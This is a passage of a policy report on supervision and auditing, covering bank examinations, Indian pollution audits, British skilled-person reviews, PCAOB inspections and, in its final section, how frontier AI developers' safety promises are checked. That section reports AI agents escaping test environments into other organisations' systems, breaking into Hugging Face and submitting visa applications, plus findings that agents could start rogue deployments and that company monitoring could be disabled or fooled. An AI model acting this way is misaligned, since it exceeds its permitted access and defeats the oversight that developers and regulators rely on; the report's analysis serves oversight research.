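Tarullo argues that supervisors need discretion because a bank can comply with a rule while defeating its purpose. International rules once let banks hold no capital against credit lines (promises to lend when the customer asks) of up to one year. Many banks then offered lines lasting just under a year, which met the rule but were riskier than the mixture of short and longer lines that regulators presumably had in mind. Silicon Valley Bank's capital was also well above the legal minimum, partly because the rules let it ignore losses on bonds it had not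 sold.

If supervisors wait for proof of harm, they may act too late, but they may have little support for acting earlier. In January 2006 US banking agencies proposed guidance to restrain risky lending on commercial property. Members of Congress from both parties complained that it would damage economic growth. More than 500 banks failed in the following years, many after heavy losses on such loans. Stricter guidance might not have saved them, but the political opposition shows why supervisors hesitate to act when business is good.

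#### The case against private findings

The banking industry argues that supervisors misuse this discretion. Two months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examinations had come to resemble management consulting and distracted supervisors from core financial risks. The open findings at the bank give this argument some support.

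Supervisors also usually deliver their findings in private. A regulator that writes a new rule generally has to publish a draft and respond to comments, but an examiner can impose a similar demand on one bank without the public knowing. A bank may accept a poorly reasoned finding because it doesn't want to antagonise its supervisor. Outsiders can't tell whether examiners are too lenient or treat banks inconsistently. The OCC did not publish its manual on findings until August 2026 (OCC, 2026).

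Tarullo accepts that banks' complaints are sometimes justified, and thinks supervisors should not quietly raise requirements that a public rule has set. But he argues that supervisors can burden banks with unnecessary demands and still overlook serious risks, partly because their agencies try to make examinations uniform. Examiners who must work through a standard list may have less chance to use their judgement.

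#### The American changes of 2025 and 2026

The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed limits on examiners' discretion in October 2025. They adopted the final version in August 2026, and it took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join them but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

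Under the new rule, examiners can issue a finding about an imprudent practice only if it has materially harmed the bank's finances, could reasonably be expected to do so, or poses a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. They can also issue findings for violations of banking law, but intend to do so only for substantive ones. A formal order based on an unsafe practice that has not yet caused harm requires that such harm or loss be likely. Examiners can mention a weakness that falls short of these standards as an "observation", but the OCC's examiners cannot ask the bank for a plan or track its response.

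The OCC and FDIC received 36 comments on their proposal. In *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), they agreed with supporters that examiners should prioritize material financial risks over paperwork and procedures. Opponents argued that poor procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble, and that banks might neglect their controls to improve their financial results. The agencies said this did not match their experience. They also argued that the new standard could have covered Silicon Valley Bank, because a considerable rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable in 2022.

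That is probably true of the wording. But Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors already had the power to issue such a finding and did not use it until November 2022. The new rule may help examiners concentrate on risks of this kind by relieving them of less important work. It could also encourage the delays that the Federal Reserve described, since examiners now have to connect a weakness to foreseeable financial harm before they can require the bank to fix it. In May 2022, for example, examiners criticised Silicon Valley Bank's board, risk management and internal audit. These weaknesses were procedural, but they help explain why the bank handled its financial risks so badly.

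The OCC can still issue a separate notice of deficiency to a large bank whose internal controls are seriously weak, even if the weakness does not meet the standard for a finding. It no longer has the special guidance on large banks with "persistent weaknesses" that ABA Banking Journal's *Updated OCC manual addresses actions against banks with ‘persistent weaknesses’* (2023) described. The agencies also state that failing to correct a finding is not by itself an unsafe practice, so a missed deadline alone does not justify a formal order on that ground.

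The agencies are reducing supervision in other ways. In February 2026 the OCC began reviewing its outstanding findings against a similar financial standard, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026). Tarullo also cites a report that the Federal Reserve plans to cut its supervision staff by 30%. It is too early to tell whether fewer findings will lead to faster repairs. A drop in open findings will be poor evidence of faster repairs, because the agencies have changed what counts as a finding.

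Supervisors can address some of the objections to secrecy without raising the threshold for findings. The OCC has now published its manual, and its *Bank Appeals Process* (2026) proposes new procedures for banks to challenge decisions. Supervisors could also publish how many findings are overdue, without naming the firms. To prevent delays like those at Silicon Valley Bank, they could require a senior official to either escalate a serious overdue finding by a fixed date or record the reason for waiting.

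## Choosing who does the checking and who pays

A supervisor can order a firm to fix only the problems a reviewer reports. A reviewer who hopes for more work from the firm may leave out the worst ones. Supervisors still rely on such reviewers because they seldom have enough staff to do all the checking themselves.

There are four common arrangements, and their details vary between countries and industries:

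| | Supervisor's own staff | Outside expert appointed at the firm's cost | Auditor the firm hires | Firm's internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | Supervisor | Supervisor, or the firm with the supervisor's approval | Firm | Firm, often through a committee of its board |
| Who pays | Supervisor, often from fees charged to the industry | Firm | Firm | Firm |
| Who sees the report first | Supervisor | Often the firm, which comments on a draft | Firm | Firm's managers and board |
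| Who can dismiss the reviewer | Supervisor | Whoever signed the contract | Firm | Firm |

Internal auditors know the firm's systems and can inspect them at any time, but their careers depend on the organisation they criticise. A supervisor that relies on their work, as the OCC often does when it closes findings, should therefore repeat some of their tests. An outside auditor is more independent but can still lose the firm as a client.

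### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat, the Indian state that tested extra factory inspections, has also required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution and sends the results to the plant and the regulator. Among other safeguards, an auditor cannot audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and can lose its certificate for an inaccurate report.

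These safeguards did not work well. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator trusted the audits so little that it barely used them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly put about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new terms for two years. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, who received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges, which were not allowed to audit these plants, repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The colleges' visits were unannounced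 and typically came ten days after the auditor's.

In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated:

d = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the repeat readings, a measure of how widely they vary. If an auditor reports 100 units, the repeat reading is 160 and s is 120, then d is −0.5, meaning the auditor reported too little pollution. The researchers averaged d over the water pollutants and over the air pollutants, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee was still 45,000.

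#### The effect on reports and pollution

At the plants that still hired their own auditors, 93% of the auditors' readings for particles from boiler chimneys were within the legal limit. In the repeat readings, 59% of these plants were over the limit. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Daily changes in pollution can make two honest readings differ, but they would not make honest readings cluster just under the limit like this.

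Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings at these plants falsely showed compliance. The new terms reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants with the new terms. This makes it unlikely that the new terms simply attracted more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the plants with the new terms. A few very dirty plants in the other group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The researchers had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had polluted heavily before.

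Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. As with the extra inspections, the milder offenders had little reason to clean up.

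#### Which changes mattered

The experiment tested the new terms as a package, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee or the repeat readings. There were too few plants to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. Without checks, an auditor can keep the higher fee and do no better work. Even with checks, an auditor who still needs the plant's business has a reason to be lenient.

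The accuracy bonus started a year later, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the plants with the new terms had been falling during the first year, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so something else that changed at the start of the second year could have contributed.

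The evidence on repeat readings is weaker. Late in the experiment, the colleges also repeated some readings at plants that hired their own auditors, without warning the auditors. Auditors who had recently had a reading repeated became more accurate at these plants, probably because they realised it could happen there again.

The new terms cost roughly $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent to reduce pollution. Duflo and colleagues estimate the benefits at about $7,300 per plant but call both figures tentative.

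It is harder to say whether these terms would work for other kinds of audit. A second team can check a chimney reading by measuring again a week later, but two competent reviewers may honestly disagree about whether a company's safety procedures are good enough. A bonus for agreeing with the second reviewer could then encourage auditors to guess what that reviewer will say. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

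### Skilled-person reviews in Britain

In Britain, section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act lets the FCA order a review of a firm by an outside reviewer, called a skilled person, at the firm's expense. The FCA can do this if it is concerned about some of the firm's activities or wants further analysis.

The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* describes two ways to appoint a reviewer, with the FCA setting the scope in both. The firm can propose a reviewer and sign the contract once the FCA has approved the choice. Or the FCA can appoint the reviewer itself, sometimes after a competitive tender in which it considers technical ability, available staff and conflicts of interest.

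The FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26* lists 31 reviews ordered that year, fewer than one for every thousand firms the FCA supervises. Twelve were about financial crime. The firm under review appointed the reviewer in 26 cases and the FCA did in 5. The number of reviews seems to be falling. The FCA ordered 6 between July and September 2025, compared with 14 in the same months of 2024 (Wiles, 2025, *FCA publishes skilled persons data for Q2 2025*). It ordered 8 between April and June 2026 and appointed none of the reviewers itself. The FCA says the number varies because it chooses whichever tool suits the problem.

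The 19 reviews completed in 2025/26 cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million each. The FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026) gives a total of about £625,000 for three of them, all reviews of insurance firms, so the other 16 averaged about £2.9 million.

One objection to these reviews is that the firm usually proposes the reviewer. The FCA can reject a bad choice, but a consultancy that wants firms to propose it again has a reason not to seem harsh. The FCA reduces this risk by setting the scope, so the reviewer and the firm can't agree to leave out an awkward subject. It can also appoint the reviewer itself if it doubts the firm's honesty.

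Cost is another problem, because a firm may have to pay millions of pounds before anyone has shown that it did something wrong. The FCA assigns dedicated supervision teams only to firms that could have the greatest impact on consumers and markets, and 27 of the 31 reviews in 2025/26 were at firms without one. Because the firm pays, the FCA has less reason to keep the work short. Much of the experience also stays with the consultants when a review ends, so the FCA may need to hire them again for the next one.

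However, these reviews let a supervisor get specialist help quickly without employing specialists in every subject. This is especially useful for a problem that comes up only a few times a year.

### Inspecting the auditors

A supervisor can check the work of the auditors that firms hire instead of replacing them. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does this for the auditors of listed companies. Congress created it in 2002, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, oversees it. The PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies every year and the others at least once every three years, and it must publish a report on each inspection.

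#### How the board chooses files

The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) shows how the board selects audits to inspect. Inspectors reviewed parts of 64 Deloitte audits. They chose 48 that seemed risky and 12 at random. A team that studies current topics, such as work that auditors send to offshore centres, chose the other 4.

Three of the 64 audits had what the PCAOB calls a Part I.A deficiency, meaning the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion. In one, Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices a client used to record revenue in some of its businesses, and one of Deloitte's samples was too small. Such a deficiency does not prove that the client's accounts were wrong. The inspectors often can't tell, because they see the auditor's files and the client's public statements but not the client's books.

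All three deficient audits were among those chosen for risk. From 2023 to 2025, inspectors found deficiencies in 21 of the 138 Deloitte audits they chose for risk (15%) and 3 of the 45 others (7%). This suggests that the PCAOB can identify riskier audits to some extent, although the numbers are small and the two rates were the same in 2023. None of the 12 random audits in 2025 had serious deficiencies, but a sample that small can only rule out a failure rate above about 22% with 95% confidence.

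The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality control private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm has not dealt with them by then. This gives the firm a strong reason to fix the problems, but its clients may not know about them in the meantime.

#### The sudden improvement in 2025

The results of the six largest firms improved sharply in 2025, as Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* records:

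| Audit firm | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| Ernst & Young (EY) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| KPMG | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| PwC | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| BDO | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Grant Thornton | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |

The combined rate for the first four firms, the Big Four, fell from 20% to 8%. EY credits its improvement to spending $1 billion on technology and staff.

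CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) is sceptical, putting the odds of such a fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. It calculates that earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. It suggests that the firms may have persuaded the PCAOB's board or the SEC to remove findings from draft reports, which they have a legal right to contest. The PCAOB published a study of the previous year's improvement but not of this one, and it completed the four firms' reports on different dates over two months rather than on one day as before. The post acknowledges that its explanation is speculative because the process is confidential.

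The calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it can't show whether audits improved, inspectors became more lenient, or the selected files were easier. An 8% rate is also less surprising when compared with earlier years, since the Big Four's rate was only 12% in 2020 before rising to 26% by 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Audit quality may not have changed that much in two years, so some of that rise may also have come from the inspections. The PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable from year to year.

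Falling deficiency rates are weak evidence that PCAOB inspections improve audits, because the inspectors produce the rates and inspect all the large firms every year, leaving no uninspected group for comparison. The Gujarat experiment is better evidence that checking auditors makes them more accurate, although it tested the checks together with other changes. The PCAOB could learn more by asking a separate team to reread a random sample of the files its inspectors had passed, much as engineering colleges rechecked the auditors' readings in Gujarat.

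#### The board's position in 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor. Over the past year the PCAOB's budget fell by 9% and its staff by about 5%, as Canadian Accountant reports. The board brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

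In September 2026 the PCAOB dropped a requirement for the largest audit firms to have an outsider examine their quality control, as Ho reports in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*. Audit firms had complained about the cost. In November the PCAOB approved a plan through 2030 and a 2027 budget of $350 million, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

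The PCAOB also plans to focus its inspections on each firm's system of quality control instead of deficiencies in particular audits. Logothetis argues that this will show whether the system consistently produces good audits. It could also help inspectors find the causes of repeated errors, which they can't learn from counting deficient files. But the Healthcare Commission also examined systems, and it passed Mid Staffordshire while patients there were receiving dangerous care. Inspectors still need to read enough audit files to find out whether the system works.

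### Terms that make reviewers more reliable

The evidence favours letting the supervisor choose the reviewer, or at least approve the choice and set the scope. In Gujarat the researchers could assign auditors at random because the audits were fairly standard. Random assignment is riskier in a specialised field, where there may be only a few qualified reviewers and some of them will have worked for the firm. The supervisor could instead pick at random from a short list of qualified reviewers without conflicts of interest. It would have to prepare the list in advance, because vetting reviewers during an emergency would take too long.

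A reviewer also needs time to learn how a complicated firm works. For this reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest appointing financial auditors for more than a year. A fixed term of perhaps three years would preserve some of that knowledge, provided the firm could not end the contract early without the supervisor's consent. Otherwise, the firm could still threaten the reviewer with dismissal, even though it had not chosen them.

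The firm can fund the review without controlling the payment, for example by paying a fee into a pool that the supervisor manages. The fee has to cover the work, and the right amount is hard to estimate for a new kind of review. If the fee is too low, specialists will refuse the job or do it less thoroughly. If the reviewer can charge by the hour without a limit, the review may become slow and expensive.

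Developers can put pressure on reviewers through access as well as money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that organisations that assess AI models depend on the developers for access to future models, so they may avoid findings that could lose them that access. A central pool would not solve this, because the developer could still refuse access, so the supervisor would have to guarantee it. Brundage and colleagues discuss payment by insurers, regulators or an industry levy but recommend none of these, because there is so little evidence. They also propose a body similar to the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors. The companies that signed the White House accord are to hire their own auditors, which is the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

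The reviewer should send the same draft to the supervisor and the firm at the same time. The firm can then correct factual errors, but the supervisor can see which findings the reviewer removes and why. This adds a few weeks to the review, so the reviewer should be free to report an urgent danger immediately.

Finally, someone independent of both the firm and the first reviewer should repeat a random part of the work. This term is the hardest to meet in a field with few experts, because it takes two qualified teams. It also gives more people access to confidential information. The second team can reduce that risk by working on the firm's premises and repeating only a few important tests, chosen after the first team has finished. The supervisor's own specialists could serve as the second team, since a small group can recheck far more reviews than it could conduct.

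## What frontier AI developers have promised and who can check it

Frontier AI developers have mostly chosen their own reviewers and decided what those reviewers may see. New laws in Europe and the United States are starting to limit that freedom, but most only entitle a public body to receive reports and do little to help it check whether the reports are true.

### What the companies declare

A company's main declaration is its safety framework, which sets out the severe risks it will test its models for and what it will do if a test goes badly. By February 2025, at least eight companies had such frameworks, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

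When developers release important models, they also publish model reports, usually called system cards, that describe the tests they ran and the results. Anthropic also publishes broader risk reports on subjects such as the dangers of letting AI carry out the company's own research.

The third kind of declaration is the incident report. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. Incident reports can be easier to check than the other kinds of declaration because the affected organisation may have its own records.

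A company can also rewrite its framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if a model approaches a danger limit. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. A company that deletes a promise can comply fully with what remains, so a compliance review should compare the current framework with earlier versions.

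### The White House accord

The newest joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

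1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
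4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Large banks have similar arrangements, but Commonwealth Bank's did not prevent its scandals.

The accord gave no dates. On 3 December the companies met the White House's AI task force and agreed to some, as Stan reports:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
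|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

These dates are in an awkward order, because each company is due to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have standards for the auditor to apply. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so the board committees may hold their first compliance reviews before any auditor has reported.

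The auditor's task is also unclear. Under the accord, the auditor is to assess whether the controls work, but the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers to hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor could read that as an instruction to test the models, but passing results wouldn't show whether the company's controls would catch a dangerous model.

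The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation, although the text mentions that laws might follow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

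The task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, could still develop into something stronger. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) help lead it. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force has asked the president's science advisers for a study of AI risks, including "model control and accountability".

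The task force is also building a system for companies to give the government early warning of hacks, security breaches and other problems. Its leaders told companies that late notification and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. An Anthropic test model prompted this warning by submitting visa applications, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

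### Who can demand evidence

To verify a report, a public body must obtain the records behind it, test the model, or send in someone who can do either. The table separates these powers from the right to receive a report. The dates and time limits for the American state laws come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

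| Law or authority | In force | What officials or the public receive | How anyone can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Documents, when the AI Office asks for them | The AI Office can evaluate models itself |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days | The state's Attorney General can pursue a suspected breach |
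| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | No compulsory outside audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Safety frameworks; model reports; summaries of risk assessments | A yearly outside audit from 2028 |
| FTC | Existing powers | Documents and testimony that it demands | It can compare them with a company's public statements |

#### The European Union

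The EU has the broadest powers. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the European Commission, through its AI Office, can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are close to those of a banking supervisor, but the AI Office has had them for only four months.

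In practice, the AI Office relies on a voluntary code of practice. A company that signs and follows the code is presumed to comply with the law. Martino Lena objects that the code lets companies decide which of their choices matter and how fully to justify them.

OpenAI, for example, counted refusals as successes when it tested its GPT-6 Astra model for dangerous abilities. A model that refuses a task may or may not be able to do it, and OpenAI's method assumes that it can. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 40. It scores 70% by OpenAI's method, 30% if refusals count as failures, and 50% if the tester leaves them out. An official comparing two companies' reports could therefore conclude that one model is more dangerous when the companies had only scored refusals differently.

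Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points where developers must make such choices. Companies would remain free to choose, but would state what they chose at each point and why. The answers would be much easier to compare, as in a thematic review, but the AI Office would still have to verify them.

#### The American states

California's SB 53 makes companies legally responsible for keeping the promises in their own frameworks. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group, argues that the law provides no systematic way to check whether they do, so the Attorney General has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General write rules about the law's definitions, but FPF's *California's SB 53* notes that under the final version, the state's Department of Technology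 can only recommend changes to the legislature.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is more favourable. It says the law's approach empowers public bodies to verify what companies claim. The two descriptions are compatible because the law provides for enforcement but not for supervision in the banking sense. California can investigate a company it suspects, but the law gives no official the routine job of checking a framework that nobody has complained about.

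New York's law depends on reports in much the same way. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services administers it. The department also supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience testing what firms say about themselves, although its examiners will need technical help with AI models. The penalties are small. The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Ofwat's maximum fine was much larger, but it was still less than Southern Water had gained.

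Lawfare reports that California and New York both use the $500 million threshold to spare smaller companies, but that startups dispute whether it frees them from the cost of complying.

Illinois is the first state to require regular outside audits of large frontier developers. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that the law also sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing their results. Developers must arrange their own audits, as factories did in Gujarat, so the results may depend heavily on whether anyone checks the auditors.

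Two other states are trying to control who can be an auditor. California has created a register of AI auditors, banned unregistered auditors from the work, and asked a state agency to convene a group to draft standards. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. These measures should keep out incompetent auditors, but they would do less to stop a competent auditor from being lenient to keep a client.

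#### The federal government

Federal officials have some strong powers but no regular way to inspect developers. An order Trump signed in mid-2026 invited companies to give national security agencies early access to the models with the greatest hacking ability. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the scheme is voluntary and does not let the government approve or block a release.

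The government can use export-control law to stop a model on national security grounds, even though the June scheme gives it no right to examine one beforehand. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used that law to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release, as the Future of Life Institute notes. The government later placed similar restrictions on an OpenAI model.

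The FTC can compel evidence from companies. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, October 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026).

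The FTC can use internal documents and testimony to test a company's public claims far better than someone who reads only its system cards. But its investigation concerns unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that openly adopts a weak framework and follows it has not deceived anyone. This power is therefore better suited to checking whether a company follows its framework than to checking whether the framework is adequate.

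### What the public scorecards measure

Outsiders have tried to judge from public information whether AI companies keep their promises. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so a thief who copied them would have the model itself.

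A zero meant that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that the company had kept the promise. Some companies that scored zero may have had good security and kept the details private. A scorecard cannot distinguish them from companies with poor security.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes a broader scorecard about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas, and sent the companies a questionnaire. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the area grades to get each company's overall grade.

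| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
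| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The five companies that answered the questionnaire have the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering is also one of the indicators and gives the experts more to credit. xAI did not answer this time, and its grade fell from D to F. The report states that there is no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but a company that had such a team and disclosed very little about it might receive the same criticism.

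The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are true. It lets the experts decide how much weight to give each indicator and does not publish their individual grades, so readers cannot tell how closely the experts agreed.

The grades also do not measure whether companies keep their promises. A company could keep every promise it has made and still lose marks, because many indicators assess whether a practice is good enough, and one records whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

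The index is more useful as a desk check because it identifies frameworks that lack measurable danger limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. A supervisor could investigate those gaps first. The supervisor could not use the grades to decide which companies to skip, since a company may have earned a good grade with a well-written account of controls that don't work.

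### Reviews that used internal evidence

METR has carried out many of the reviews that go beyond public documents. Its most ambitious one covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR assessed whether AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own, might start operating inside a company without any human's knowledge or permission. It calls this a rogue deployment.

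METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that each company gave it access to its most capable internal models and to their unedited reasoning. The companies also supplied confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which confidential facts METR could publish.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. A scorecard based on public documents could not have established this.

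The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. METR discloses that any company could have withdrawn, even after reading its private report, without METR telling the public, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could also remove confidential details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the details highly relevant to its conclusions.

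METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it acknowledges that this affected its decisions. It was slow to challenge redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but the omissions all favour the companies, so it is safer to treat the problems in the report as a minimum.

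METR's other reviews, including its comments on several of Anthropic's risk reports, are narrower. For one report, METR read a draft of an internal review and sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions, as described in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). This resembles a desk check with better documents, since Anthropic supplied the evidence.

METR has also tested whether controls work. One of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October 2026, METR published a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. These exercises resemble known-case tests. They give better evidence about daily operation than any description of a monitoring system, but three weeks of work by one or two people can't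 show that they found every weakness.

#### Six days at OpenAI

In August 2026, METR published an investigation of an incident at OpenAI in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigation was voluntary, and its terms show how much access such an investigation can get. Two METR employees and one person from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the start of METR's account. They focused on one week in July. METR took no payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

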